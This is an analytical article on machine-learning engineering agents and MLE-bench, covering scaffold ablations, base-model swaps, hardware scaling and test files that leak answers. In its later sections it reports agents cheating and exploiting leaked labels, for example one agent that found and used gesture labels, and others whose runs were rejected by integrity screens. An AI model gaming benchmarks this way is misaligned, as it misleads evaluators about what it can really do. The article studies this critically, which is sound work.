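Every program in every run is evaluated on the same split, and a separate container does the scoring. In the ablation, where workers made their own splits and reported their own scores, percentile rank at 24 hours fell from 71.8 to 56.8. That is a loss of 15.0 points, as the paper's results table reports, but its text gives 13.0. By either figure, this was the most valuable of the three software components that Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested. AIRA2's percentile rank rose from 71.8 at 24 hours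 to 76.0 at 72 hours with this component, but did not improve over that period without it.

The share of runs that won gold at 24 hours was nearly the same with hidden scoring (32.2%) as without it (30.7%). The standard errors are near five points, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that self-grading ruined some runs completely and didn't harm the best ones, as an occasional bug would.

Earlier researchers had attributed the decline over long runs to overfitting, in which the agent tailors its programs to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this by choosing the final program in two ways, once with the search data, which AIRA2 had been optimising against for hours, and once with the untouched final 10%. The results were nearly the same, and test performance kept rising in both cases. They conclude that inconsistent scoring caused the earlier decline. They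 also suspect that noisy scores affected the AIRA-dojo experiments, since a better search policy helps little if the scores guiding it are wrong.

The method has two drawbacks. AIRA2 never trains on the 20% of labelled data it sets aside, even for its final submission. Someone also has to prepare the split for each competition, whereas AIDE makes its own. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that future agents could prepare the split themselves.

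### Workers that take several steps

AIDE's operators are single prompts, so the base model must write each new script without running anything first. AIRA2's workers use a method called ReAct, in which the model reasons about the problem, runs a command, reads the result and repeats. A worker can look at the data, try an idea on a small sample, fix errors as they appear, and submit a program only when it is ready.

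Multi-step workers mainly helped AIRA2 improve faster. With them, it led the single-prompt version by 5.5 percentile points at three hours (59.9 against 54.4), 3.2 at 24 hours (71.8 against 68.6) and 2.3 at 72 hours. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the later differences are weak evidence that multi-step workers help on long runs.

The gap probably narrows because evolution can fix the same mistakes, only more slowly. AIRA2 passes each script's output and error messages on to the next prompt, so the single-prompt version needs another attempt or two to fix a mistake that a multi-step worker would fix at once. Toledo and colleagues had called the operators the bottleneck in AIDE, but single prompts still reached a percentile rank of 68.6 in AIRA2, which scores its programs more reliably. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect multi-step work to matter more in tasks that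 involve browsing the web or using other outside tools, which their workers didn't have.

### Memory and returning to earlier work

A day of experiments produces far more text than a base model can take in at once. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science*, designed ML-Master 2.0 around this problem. The agent writes a research plan with several directions, carries them out in parallel, and then writes a new plan. Its memory has three layers:

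1. For the current plan, it keeps the full record of code, errors and scores.
2. When a plan is finished, a language model condenses that record into a short summary of what worked and what didn't, and the details leave the prompt.
3. At the end of a competition, a language model writes down general lessons and files them with a description of the task. In a new competition, the agent retrieves lessons from tasks with similar descriptions.

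In a competition about online requests for free pizza, this kept the longest prompt to about 70,000 tokens, compared with more than 200,000 for the full history.

Zhu and colleagues filled ML-Master 2.0's third layer with lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions before its MLE-bench runs. When the agent entered a competition on apple leaf diseases, for instance, it already had advice about which image model to start from and how to vary the training images. It later found that the key improvement was using a larger network with higher-resolution images, and it stored that finding in the second layer.

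Zhu and colleagues excluded MLE-bench's own competitions from the 407. But Kaggle runs some contests as yearly series, so the 407 could still include competitions closely related to the test problems. The 24-hour limit also doesn't include the work of preparing the lessons.

On MLE-bench Lite, the full agent won medals in 16 of the 22 competitions (72.7%). Without the summaries it won 13 (59.1%), and without the lessons from other competitions it won 12 (54.5%). Without the first layer it won only five (22.7%), but that version also lacked the summaries and couldn't revise its code after running it. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, and the apparent difference between removing the summaries and removing the lessons is a single medal, worth 4.5 points.

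Notes can't restore a trained model or a processed dataset, so ScienceFlow saves the whole workspace. Each saved state contains the code, trained models, intermediate data, notes and validation results at one point in the run, and the agent can restore it exactly. Whenever the prompt is nearly full, or the base model replies without taking an action, the agent chooses whether to continue from the current state or an earlier one, and whether to extend the existing approach or try a new one. Its developers call this re-anchoring. A separate execution controller allocates the GPUs and stops jobs that look unlikely to produce anything useful in the remaining time.

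ScienceFlow's developers traced one 24-hour run in a competition on telling icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. State 2 had a validation loss of 0.1100, where lower is better. State 59 combined neural networks saved in states 2 and 53. Further work on neural networks alone brought no improvement, so the agent restored state 59 and began training decision-tree models on features the saved networks had already extracted. This meant it did not have to retrain the networks.

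This led to state 112, where a tree model combined the networks' outputs with information about the radar's angle. The agent next tried stacking several models, saw no improvement, and returned to state 112 to try a different approach. By state 123, which reused more of the networks saved earlier, the loss had fallen to 0.0597. When the developers checked the test scores afterwards, they had improved too.

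Two workers shared one GPU throughout the run. The controller stopped one job that kept the CPU busy without using the GPU. When a large job couldn't start, the controller switched to a much lighter one, which produced a valid submission in 14 seconds. ScienceFlow won a medal in this competition in all three of its runs.

The ablations on MLE-bench Lite suggest that both mechanisms matter. The full agent reached 80.3%, compared with 66.7% without re-anchoring and 69.7% without execution control. Neither reduced version improved its rate after the first 12 hours, while the full agent rose from 77.3% to 80.3%. In a competition on detecting eye disease, removing execution control delayed the median first medal from 5.2 hours to 8.1 hours.

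These figures count a competition as won as soon as any result reaches a medal, even if the agent's final choice is worse. The full agent's rate is identical to its main score on Lite, so either it never lost a medal once it had one, or the main score uses the same generous count.

ScienceFlow tested the quality of the re-anchoring decisions in a separate experiment, which took seven decisions from one competition and replayed each of the four options three times, with four hours per replay. The agent's original choice had the best average result, or tied for it, in five of the seven cases. In its worst mistake, the agent kept extending its current work near the end of the run, when restoring a strong earlier state would have worked better. Seven decisions from one competition are too few to give a general success rate, but the agent did better than chance, since picking at random would find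 the best of four options about twice in seven.

### Why the losses can't be added up

The table lists the ablation results at 24 hours. AIRA2's figures are percentile ranks on MLE-bench-30, and the others are medal rates on MLE-bench Lite.

| Agent | Component removed | Full agent | Without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA2 | Hidden, fixed scoring | 71.8 | 56.8 | 15.0 |
| AIRA2 | Evolution | 71.8 | 64.0 | 7.8 |
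| AIRA2 | Multi-step workers | 71.8 | 68.6 | 3.2 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Record of current work, and revision of code | 72.7 | 22.7 | 50.0 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Lessons from other competitions | 72.7 | 54.5 | 18.2 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | Summaries of finished work | 72.7 | 59.1 | 13.6 |
| ScienceFlow | Re-anchoring | 80.3 | 66.7 | 13.6 |
| ScienceFlow | Execution control | 80.3 | 69.7 | 10.6 |

Adding these losses together does not show how much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold. For ML-Master 2.0 they total 81.8 points, more than the agent's original score of 72.7. This is partly because removing the first layer also removed the second, so the sum counts the summaries twice.

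When a medal depends on two components, removing either one loses it, so the same medal is counted in both losses. ScienceFlow won a medal in a leaf classification competition in all three runs, but won none there without re-anchoring or without execution control. Over the 66 runs on Lite, the agent won nine fewer medals without re-anchoring and seven fewer without execution control. Both losses include the same three leaf classification medals.

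Components can also compensate for each other, in which case adding up their separate losses underestimates their combined effect. AIRA2 loses little without multi-step workers because evolution gives it further chances to fix its mistakes. If both were removed, it might lose much more than the 11.0 points that the two separate losses add up to, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed only one component at a time.

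The loss from removing a component is not a reliable estimate of the gain from adding it to an older scaffold. Tree search did not raise scores with AIDE's operators but added a point or two with the improved operators, so its value depended on the operators it was used with. Developers also tune the rest of an agent to work with the component they later remove, which can exaggerate the loss. Each of these ablations used only one base model, and a model that makes fewer coding mistakes might benefit less from a mechanism that recovers from them.

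### General methods and Kaggle-specific ones

A scaffold that only helps with Kaggle competitions gives little evidence about whether a released model could speed up AI research. ML-Master 2.0's lessons are the clearest case of tuning to the benchmark, and its prompts also describe the base model as a Kaggle Grandmaster, the site's highest title. Without the lessons, it still scored 54.5% in a single run on Lite, well above the 34.3% that Chan and colleagues measured for AIDE with o1-preview, the best agent of 2024. So a large part of its lead over that agent came from other parts of the scaffold or from its newer base model.

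Saved workspaces, execution control and multi-step workers are not specific to Kaggle. ScienceFlow's developers used the same core system on 12 scientific design tasks, including some on proteins and superconductors, and changed mainly the task instructions. They compared it with four general-purpose coding agents that had the same base model and two-hour limit. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best possible result scores 100, ScienceFlow averaged 54.4 and the runner-up 51.4. That lead is small, and each agent attempted each task only once. ScienceFlow also came third on the hardest track of a European Space Agency competition on planning spacecraft routes, after a ten-day run.

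AIRA2's hidden scoring should work for any problem with plenty of labelled data and an agreed measure of success. Much of AI research has neither. For example, a researcher trying to explain why a model behaves oddly has no set of known answers from which to hold back 10%. On AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 machine learning research tasks, AIRA2 legitimately beat the best published result on six. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the techniques behind those results, such as averaging several models, as typical of Kaggle competitors rather than as fundamental advances.

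The search policy may be the component that transfers least well to other tasks. With DeepSeek-R1, AIRA's tree search was the best of Toledo and colleagues' agents on MLE-bench Lite, but it tied for last among the six agents on FML-bench's research problems. On FML-bench the base model was different and the agents lacked some of their own tools, so the change of task may not fully explain the result. Still, a developer who chose a search policy for its Kaggle medals could easily have chosen one that does poorly on other research.

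## What a newer base model adds when the scaffold stays the same

The ablations changed the scaffold around a fixed base model. The opposite experiment keeps the scaffold and replaces the base model, and the change in score is the model effect. Chan and colleagues ran that experiment with AIDE in 2024, but few teams have deliberately run it since. Most later evidence comes from teams that reused a scaffold with a newer model months later, often with other changes.

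| Scaffold | Older base model | Newer base model | Medal rates | Gain | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | o1-preview | o3 with GPT-4.1 | 22.4% → 30.2% | 7.8 | two models instead of one |
| R&D-Agent | o3 with GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | 30.2% → 35.1% | 4.9 | 12 hours instead of 24 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 59.6% → 64.4% | 4.9 | possibly the scaffold |
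| MLEvolve | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 61.3% → 65.3% | 4.0 | possibly code and hardware |
| AIRA2 (MLE-bench-30) | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 57.8% → 72.2% | 14.4 | none reported |

All five replacements raised the medal rate, but only AIRA2's comes close to a controlled experiment. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used the same design and eight GPUs with both models. Over 90 runs per model (30 competitions, three times each), AIRA2 won 52 medals in 24 hours with the older model and 65 with the newer one. With the newer model, it also reached a percentile rank of 71.7 after three hours, about the same as the older model's 71.8 after 24 hours.

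Each of AIRA2's medal rates has a standard error of about five points, so the 14.4-point difference between the two models has a standard error of about seven. That calculation ignores that both models were tested on the same 30 competitions, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.

MLEvolve gained only 4.0 points from the same change of model. The mix of competitions doesn't explain why AIRA2 gained more. MLEvolve's rate stayed at 80.3% in the Low tier and rose by 6.1 points in Medium and 4.5 in High. Reweighting those changes to match MLE-bench-30, which has 5 Low, 20 Medium and 5 High competitions, gives a gain of only 4.8 points. AIRA2 may have benefited more from the newer model because it had eight GPUs and 24 hours, while *MLEvolve* reports one GPU and 12 hours for its newer result. The difference may also be due to chance.

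R&D-Agent has the longest series of entries, but it is also the least controlled. The middle entry combined two models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. GPT-5 was given half as much time as its predecessors, so the 4.9-point gain probably understates what it added. The three entries also span more than four months, and the leaderboard doesn't record which version of the code each one used.

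The Baidu agent that scored 59.6% was probably Famou-Agent 2.0 with Gemini-2.5-Pro, as the leaderboard lists it. The leaderboard has a separate entry for the original Famou-Agent, at 43.6% with the same base model. *ScienceFlow* lists the 59.6% result, with identical scores in every tier, as plain "Famou-Agent" and uses the 2.0 label only for the 64.4% result with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview. If that labeling were right, Baidu would have changed both the scaffold and the model between the two results.

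Scaffolds with the same version number can still differ in code. If the scaffold did stay the same, the new model added 4.9 points, less than a third of the 16.0 points that Baidu had gained by upgrading the scaffold around Gemini-2.5-Pro.

### Newer models that did little better, or worse

A newer model can also do worse in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. In Microsoft's 2025 paper on R&D-Agent, Yang, Yang and colleagues report that ML-Master won medals in 16.9% of runs with GPT-5, compared with 29.3% with DeepSeek-R1, which is about seven months older. GPT-5 reached 35.1% in R&D-Agent, so it was capable of much more. The DeepSeek-R1 figure matches the ML-Master team's own leaderboard entry, but the GPT-5 figure comes from a competitor, which had less reason to tune ML-Master for a new model. Still, the result shows that putting a newer model into an old scaffold doesn't guarantee a gain.

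In Google's tests of AIDE, replacing Gemini-2.5-Pro with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview raised the High-tier score by only 2.2 points, from a starting score of 15.6%. Famou-Agent 2.0 gained the same 2.2 points from the same change, starting from 40.0%. On these hard competitions, the choice between the two scaffolds changed the score about ten times as much as the choice between the two models, although the teams used different machines.

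Price is also a poor guide to how well a base model will score. ScienceFlow's developers tried four base models on one competition, with three runs each and the same 24-hour limit. The score was AUROC, which measures how well predictions separate two classes, with 1 being perfect. GLM-5.1 averaged 0.9947 for $5.81, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview averaged 0.9882 for about ten cents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, the larger of the two DeepSeek models, came last with 0.9847. One competition isn't enough to rank the models in general, but ScienceFlow also used the cheap Flash model on the full benchmark.

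In these cases the model and scaffold interact, so part of a score depends on how well the two suit each other. How much this matters varies between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement was 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of published research. Both estimates are rough (the first could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.58), but a ranking of models from a single scaffold is more reliable on some benchmarks than on others.

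### Praxist against Claude Code

If newer models can plan and debug on their own, they may need less help from a scaffold. The largest relevant test is in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (2026), where Li, Murtadha and colleagues compared Praxist, their specialised scaffold, with Claude Code on all 75 competitions.

In Praxist, 12 workers run deliberately different experiments on each competition. Language models acting as reviewers then sort the findings into those to build on, those to check and those to avoid, and they plan the next round. Praxist used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.8 with its maximum thinking budget. Both could run up to eight experiments at once on H100 GPUs, and had 24 hours for 70 of the competitions and 36 hours for the other five.

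| | Praxist with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Medals | 60 (80.0%) | 55 (73.3%) |
| Gold medals | 49 | 34 |
| Low tier | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Medium tier | 81.6% | 76.3% |
| High tier | 60.0% | 53.3% |
| Better score, of 70 competitions both completed | 33 | 36 |
| Recorded model cost | $3,054 | $38,370 |

Praxist won more medals, especially gold, because its scores met medal thresholds more often. But Claude Code had the better score in slightly more of the competitions that both completed.

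The five-medal lead is fragile because it depends on how five competitions are counted. Claude Code has no accepted score in these five after the benchmark's screen for severe cheating, and Li and colleagues count them all as failures. If it had fairly won medals in all five, the two agents would have tied at 60. Two of the five (pizza requests and gesture recognition) are on MLE-bench's list of competitions whose files leak the answers.

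Praxist also benefited from counting its best-graded attempt in each competition, although Li and colleagues first rejected 90,423 attempts across the benchmark, mostly for failing integrity checks. Selecting attempts by test score raised the scores of Toledo and colleagues' agents on Lite by 9 to 13 points, more than Praxist's lead of 6.7 points. If Claude Code had to choose its own submissions, it might have matched or beaten Praxist under the same rules.

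Because each had only one pass, luck could also explain a good part of the five-medal gap, though probably not all of it, since ScienceFlow's three passes differed by at most three medals. Li and colleagues were also testing their own system against a baseline they had set up themselves. They were strict in some respects, though, and in nine competitions they threw out Praxist's best result because it came from a contaminated line of work. This lowered the medal in four of them.

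The difference in cost is far too large for these problems to explain. Praxist used its model heavily, processing about 115 billion input tokens, roughly 900 times as many as AIDE used with o1-preview in 2024. Its cost stayed low because DeepSeek's prices are low and 96% of the input was repeated text, which DeepSeek bills at less than a hundredth of the normal rate. Some of the tokens also went to the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The result therefore shows what a cheap model can do when a scaffold uses it on a very large scale.

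Li and colleagues changed the model and the scaffold together, so their comparison can't show how much either one contributed. Measuring that would require testing at least one of the two missing pairings, Praxist with Opus 4.8 or Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### The same models in two scaffolds

*MLExpert* (2026) provides the kind of pairing that the Praxist comparison lacks. Du, Shi and colleagues ran several base models on MLE-bench Lite in their own scaffold and compared the results with those of the same models in Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their scaffold saves each attempt and its results, and has tools for running experiments and returning to earlier work. It imposes no search rule, so the base model decides what to do next. Agents had 12 hours and one H200 GPU for each competition.

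| Base model | Du and colleagues' scaffold | General tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% (Claude Code) | −4.5 |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% (Claude Code) | −7.6 |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% (Claude Code) | +10.6 |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | +3.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% (Codex) | +13.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% (Claude Code) | −4.5 |
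| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% (Claude Code) | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% (Codex) | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% (Codex) | +4.5 |

The specialised scaffold scores higher than the general tool for five models and lower for three, with an average lead of about two points. For the larger models, from MiniMax M3 down, each figure comes from a single run, in which one medal is worth 4.5 points. Apart from MiniMax M3, these models' scores differ by at most one medal between scaffolds. Du and colleagues took the general-tool results for Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol from another paper.

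The choice of model made a much larger difference. In Du and colleagues' scaffold, the medal rate ranged from 37.9% to 77.3% across models. The three models with the lowest rates there also had the three lowest rates in the general tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol came first in one setup and GLM-5.3 in the other.

This is weaker evidence against elaborate scaffolds than it looks, because Du and colleagues' scaffold leaves most decisions to the model, much as Claude Code does. Lite also does little to distinguish strong agents from one another. Six of the ten results in ScienceFlow's main comparison have the same Low-tier rate, 80.3%, although their rates on the full benchmark range from 61.3% to 70.2%. A better scaffold could win many more medals in the Medium tier without changing its Lite score.

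Du and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview in their scaffold, where it won medals in 14 of the 22 competitions. Praxist won medals in 20 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it had at least twice as much time, more GPUs and a more generous selection rule. The six extra medals are therefore only a rough upper estimate of what its scaffold contributed.

MLExpert itself shows another way for a released model's score to rise. It began as Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model with published weights, and Du and colleagues trained it further:

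1. Training on examples of coding and tool use raised its rate from 37.9% to 47.0%.
2. Examples of stronger models solving machine learning and scientific problems raised it to 62.1%.
3. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model according to the results of its own experiments, raised it to 72.7%.

Du and colleagues excluded training tasks that overlapped with MLE-bench. The improvement also carried over to Claude Code, where the rate rose from 42.4% to 69.7%, so it didn't depend on the scaffold used in training. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can improve the model itself as well as the software around it. In this case the improvement was larger than any in the table of comparisons that held the scaffold constant.

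### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

One interpretation of these results is that newer models can do what scaffolds used to do for them. AIDE, for example, kept GPT-4o from stopping early. A model that persists, debugs and plans without such help should score about as well in a simple scaffold as in an elaborate one. The other interpretation is that scaffolds let cheaper models match more expensive ones. In that case, a cheap model in a good scaffold should score as well as an expensive one in a general tool, and switching to the expensive model within the good scaffold should add little.

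For the strongest models, the best-controlled evidence favours absorption. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared leading open-source scaffolds with a minimal coding agent, using the same frontier model and the same amount of time for each. The minimal agent could read and write files and run commands, and worked in a single session. The elaborate scaffolds had no advantage over it.

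*Reasoning as Gradient*, from Microsoft, supports the same conclusion. It introduces Gome, an agent that diagnoses each result and makes a directed change instead of trying many alternatives, as tree search does. Across ten base models, tree search did better than Gome with the weaker ones, but Gome improved relative to tree search as the models got stronger.

Scores on ordinary coding tasks can also be fairly stable across scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one model scored between 84.1% and 90.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, in eight scaffold configurations. These are the developer's own figures. Coding tasks also usually give quicker and clearer feedback than a day of machine learning experiments.

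AIRA2 provides some evidence that a stronger model can still benefit from a larger system. Hambardzumyan and colleagues modelled percentile rank P as a function of the number of parallel workers N and the hours t:

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

The parameter β controls how much extra workers help. The AIRA2 paper estimated β with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and kept it fixed for Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, fitting only α and γ to runs with one or two workers. The formula then predicted the eight-worker results with a typical error of 3.6 percentile points. With the published parameter values and base-10 logarithms, going from one worker to eight adds about 16 points at 24 hours with the older model and 13 with the newer one, which had less room to improve. Extra workers therefore remained useful, but each brought its own GPU, so the gain isn't purely from software.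 The formula also underestimates the newer model's fast start, predicting a score of about 62 at three hours, while AIRA2 reached 71.7.

Agents built on cheap models can catch up with agents built on more expensive ones. ScienceFlow scored 70.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview, beating MLEvolve's 65.3% with Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview, and Praxist at least came close to Claude Code with Opus 4.8, even after allowing for Praxist's advantages. But both cheap-model agents relied on long runs or heavy hardware use. The choice of model also still matters when the scaffold is good, since newer models added 4.0 to 14.4 points in Famou-Agent 2.0, MLEvolve and AIRA2.

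The two interpretations are compatible, because both imply that an elaborate scaffold helps a weak model more than a strong one. The data support this, with exceptions such as MiniMax M3, one of the larger models, which won three more medals in Du and colleagues' scaffold than in Codex. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports that the same base model's performance can vary dramatically between scaffolds. Claude Code is itself a well-developed scaffold, so its strong results partly reflect scaffolding work that has moved from specialised agents into general tools.

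Agents with similar average scores can also differ widely in which tasks they solve. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that different scaffolds on CORE-Bench often solved different tasks with the same model. With either Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.4, the scaffolds together solved every task. That 100% is an upper bound that no real agent reached, because choosing the right scaffold for each task would have required knowing the results in advance. Still, an assessor who tests a strong model in one good scaffold can miss tasks that the model could complete in another.

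## Gains from more hardware, longer runs and leaked answers

An agent's medal rate can rise even when its base model and scaffold stay the same. With more hours or more GPUs, it can try more programs and train larger networks. If it has access to the test answers, it can score well without doing either. Scores also depend on how a team selects and reports its results.

The most direct comparison of running times comes from Fractal, which submitted two entries for its agent PiEvolve on the same day. PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of runs with 12 hours per competition and in 61.3% with 24 hours, a difference of about seven medals per pass through the benchmark, five of them in the Medium tier. Unfinished runs count as failures in both entries, so part of the gap could come from runs that Fractal didn't complete.

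The table lists comparisons in which developers mainly changed the run time or the hardware. AIRA2's figures are for MLE-bench-30, and the others are for the full benchmark.

| Agent | Change | Medal rates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE with GPT-4o | 24 → 100 hours | 8.7% → 11.8% | 3.1 |
| AIDE with GPT-4o | one A10 → two | 8.7% → 10.2% | 1.5 |
| PiEvolve | 12 → 24 hours | 52.0% → 61.3% | 9.3 |
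| Pro² Agent | 24 → 48 hours | 70.7% → 76.0% | 5.3 |
| MARS and MARS+ | one GPU → two | 56.0% → 62.7% | 6.7 |
| ScienceFlow | at most one GPU → at most two | 63.6% → 70.2% | 6.7 |
| AIRA2, one GPU | 24 → 72 hours | 41.1% → 51.1% | 10.0 |
| AIRA2, 24 hours | one H200 → eight | 41.1% → 57.8% | 16.7 |

MARS+ may differ from MARS in more than its second GPU. ScienceFlow's one-GPU figure is an estimate that its developers worked out from the records of existing runs, without running the agent again. In this estimate, their best run drops from 54 medals to 48. *ScienceFlow* lists exactly six competitions in which the agent used two GPUs and won a medal, so the developers apparently counted all six as lost. With only one GPU, the agent might still have won some of those medals by using smaller networks, so 6.7 points is probably too high.

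Extra time helps far more in some competitions than in others. Counting the best of its three runs, ScienceFlow had a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end. In four image competitions, its first medal took more than 22 hours on average, so it would probably have missed all four medals with a 12-hour limit. But its GPU utilization averaged only 27.5% in the 54 competitions with full records.

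In 2024, extra hardware made almost no difference. Chan and colleagues ran AIDE with GPT-4o on a machine without a GPU and got 9.1%, compared with 8.7% on the standard machine and 10.2% with a second GPU. They read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the second GPU. AIDE tests one script at a time, while AIRA2 gives every GPU its own worker, so part of what looks like a hardware gain in 2026 needed a newer scaffold.

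The GPUs have also changed. The default A10 has 24 GB of memory, while Praxist's H100s usually have 80 GB and AIRA2's H200s have 141 GB. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 is about eight times as fast as an A10 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training neural networks. AIRA2's eight H200s have 47 times the GPU memory of the default machine. Two entries that both list "24 hours" can therefore have used very different amounts of computing.

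More computing power helps because an agent learns mainly by running programs, which is slow. Hambardzumyan and colleagues estimate that an agent that waits for each experiment to finish can test only about one to 20 programs a day in the most demanding competitions. Ko and colleagues replaced some of these runs with a small model, MLE-World, which they trained to predict what a program would print, including its errors and validation score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of new programs. Given 12 hours per competition, the agent AIDE spent less time running programs with MLE-World than without it, and its average performance was up to 22.1% higher. However, Ko and colleagues trained MLE-World on about 497,000 programs from the same 17 competitions they tested it on, so the gain could be much smaller in a new competition.

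### AIRA2's scaling law

AIRA2 has the most systematic data on hardware and time. The table gives its percentile ranks with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, and its medal rate at 24 hours. In the last row, the eight workers share nothing with one another.

| GPUs | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | Medal rate, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 | 41.1% |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 | 55.6% |
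| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 | 57.8% |
| 8, no sharing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 | 45.9% |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the first four GPUs. Going from four to eight added 0.6 percentile points at 24 hours, well within the standard errors of about 3.5 points, and nothing at 72 hours.

As a reminder, Hambardzumyan and colleagues modelled the percentile rank P in these runs as

P = 100 · g / (g + 1), where g = α · log(γt + 1) · log(βN + 1)

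The fitted values for Gemini-3-Pro-Preview are α = 0.973, γ = 2.631 and β = 4.854. For one worker (N = 1) and 24 hours (t = 24), with base-10 logarithms:

1. γt + 1 = 2.631 × 24 + 1 = 64.1, and its logarithm is 1.807.
2. βN + 1 = 4.854 × 1 + 1 = 5.85, and its logarithm is 0.767.
3. g = 0.973 × 1.807 × 0.767 = 1.35.
4. P = 100 × 1.35 / 2.35 = 57.4.

The observed value was 56.8. For eight workers the formula gives 73.8, and the observed value was 71.8.

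Starting from one worker and 24 hours, adding a second worker raises the prediction by 7.0 points, and adding a second day raises it by 3.7. Both logarithms flatten as their inputs grow, and 24 hours is much further along the time curve than one worker is along the worker curve.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed budget of C GPU-hours. The product of the two logarithms is largest when γt equals βN, which happens when N is about √(γC/β). For 24 GPU-hours, N is 3.6, which rounds to four workers running for six hours each. The predicted percentile rank is then 61.0, compared with 57.4 for one worker running for 24 hours. If the budget doubles, the best split uses about 1.4 times as many workers, each running about 1.4 times as long.

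At small budgets, measured runs give only weak evidence that parallel workers outperform a single worker with the same GPU-hours. Eight GPUs for three hours and one GPU for 24 hours both use 24 GPU-hours. The eight-GPU runs had a higher percentile rank (59.9 against 56.8) but a lower medal rate (38.9% against 41.1%), and neither difference exceeds its standard error. The advantage of parallel workers grew with larger budgets, reaching 7.5 percentile points at 144 GPU-hours.

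Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula that approaches 100 as workers or hours increase without limit. That ceiling is an assumption, so the formula isn't evidence that enough hardware would take an agent to the top of every leaderboard. The fitted formula also predicts a gain of four points between four and eight GPUs at 24 hours, but the agent gained less than one.

### Why separate runs level off

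Eight workers that shared nothing with each other had a percentile rank of 54.7 after three hours, compared with 41.3 for an agent on a single GPU. But they gained only 1.2 points between 24 and 72 hours, while the single-GPU agent, which builds on its earlier programs, nearly caught up.

These workers started from scratch every time, and AIRA2 kept the best program at the end. If attempts are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the hundredth has only a one in 100 chance of beating all the earlier ones, so improvements soon become rare, however many GPUs are running. Workers that share their programs avoid this because they can start from the best work so far, which makes later attempts better on average.

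An evaluator who rents eight GPUs and runs eight copies of an ordinary agent can therefore underestimate what the model could do with that hardware. The copies will find most of their improvements on the first day, and the flat curve afterwards will look like the model's limit.

### Competitions that give away their answers

MLE-bench's maintainers list faults in 11 of the 75 competitions. Four of them let an agent read the answers, or something close to them, from the files it receives:

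- In the pizza-request competition (Low tier), agents predict whether someone who asked for a free pizza online got one. One data field contains the giver's username, which reveals the outcome. The maintainers say that the benchmark should drop this competition.
- In the gesture-recognition competition (Medium), the test files contain the names of the gestures and their start times. One team reported the fault after its own agent had found and used the labels. Sorting them by time reproduces the answers without training any model.
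- In the kidney competition (Medium), agents mark structures in microscope images. A file supplied with each test image makes a nearly perfect score easy.
- In the smartphone competition (High), agents work out a phone's position from satellite signals. Log files in the test data make a perfect score easy.

An agent that exploited all four, and would otherwise have won no medals on them, would gain four medals, or 5.3 points on the full benchmark. Within each tier, it could gain at most 4.5 points in Low, 5.3 in Medium and 6.7 in High. Even if the best agent of 2024 used none of these leaks and an agent of 2026 used all of them, they would account for only about a tenth of the rise from 17% to 70%. This limit covers only known leaks, and there may be others.

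The actual effect is usually smaller, because strong agents can win some of these medals fairly. ScienceFlow won no medal in the smartphone competition, so it didn't make good use of that leak. On the pizza task, an agent that read the username field would score 1. ScienceFlow's mean score was 0.771, so at least one of its three runs didn't use the field. Its gesture predictions also contained many errors. The kidney result is harder to judge, because the score was 0.968 out of 1 and the first medal took only 27 minutes on average.

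The other seven faults don't reveal answers, and some make a competition harder. Some test molecules are missing from the files for the chemistry competition in which AIRA2 reached gold. In a speech-recognition competition, a preparation script produces far more kinds of label than it should. ScienceFlow's developers won a medal there using a corrected version of the script, but their table lists other teams' scores as published. The correction could give ScienceFlow an advantage of up to 1.3 points in that comparison.

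### Flagged entries and the missing second version

The leaderboard has a column for known leakage. For entries after 24 April 2025, a tick means the team reported that its agent used leaked test labels. The agent behind an entry without a tick may still have used them, because an agent can find a leak without its developers noticing.

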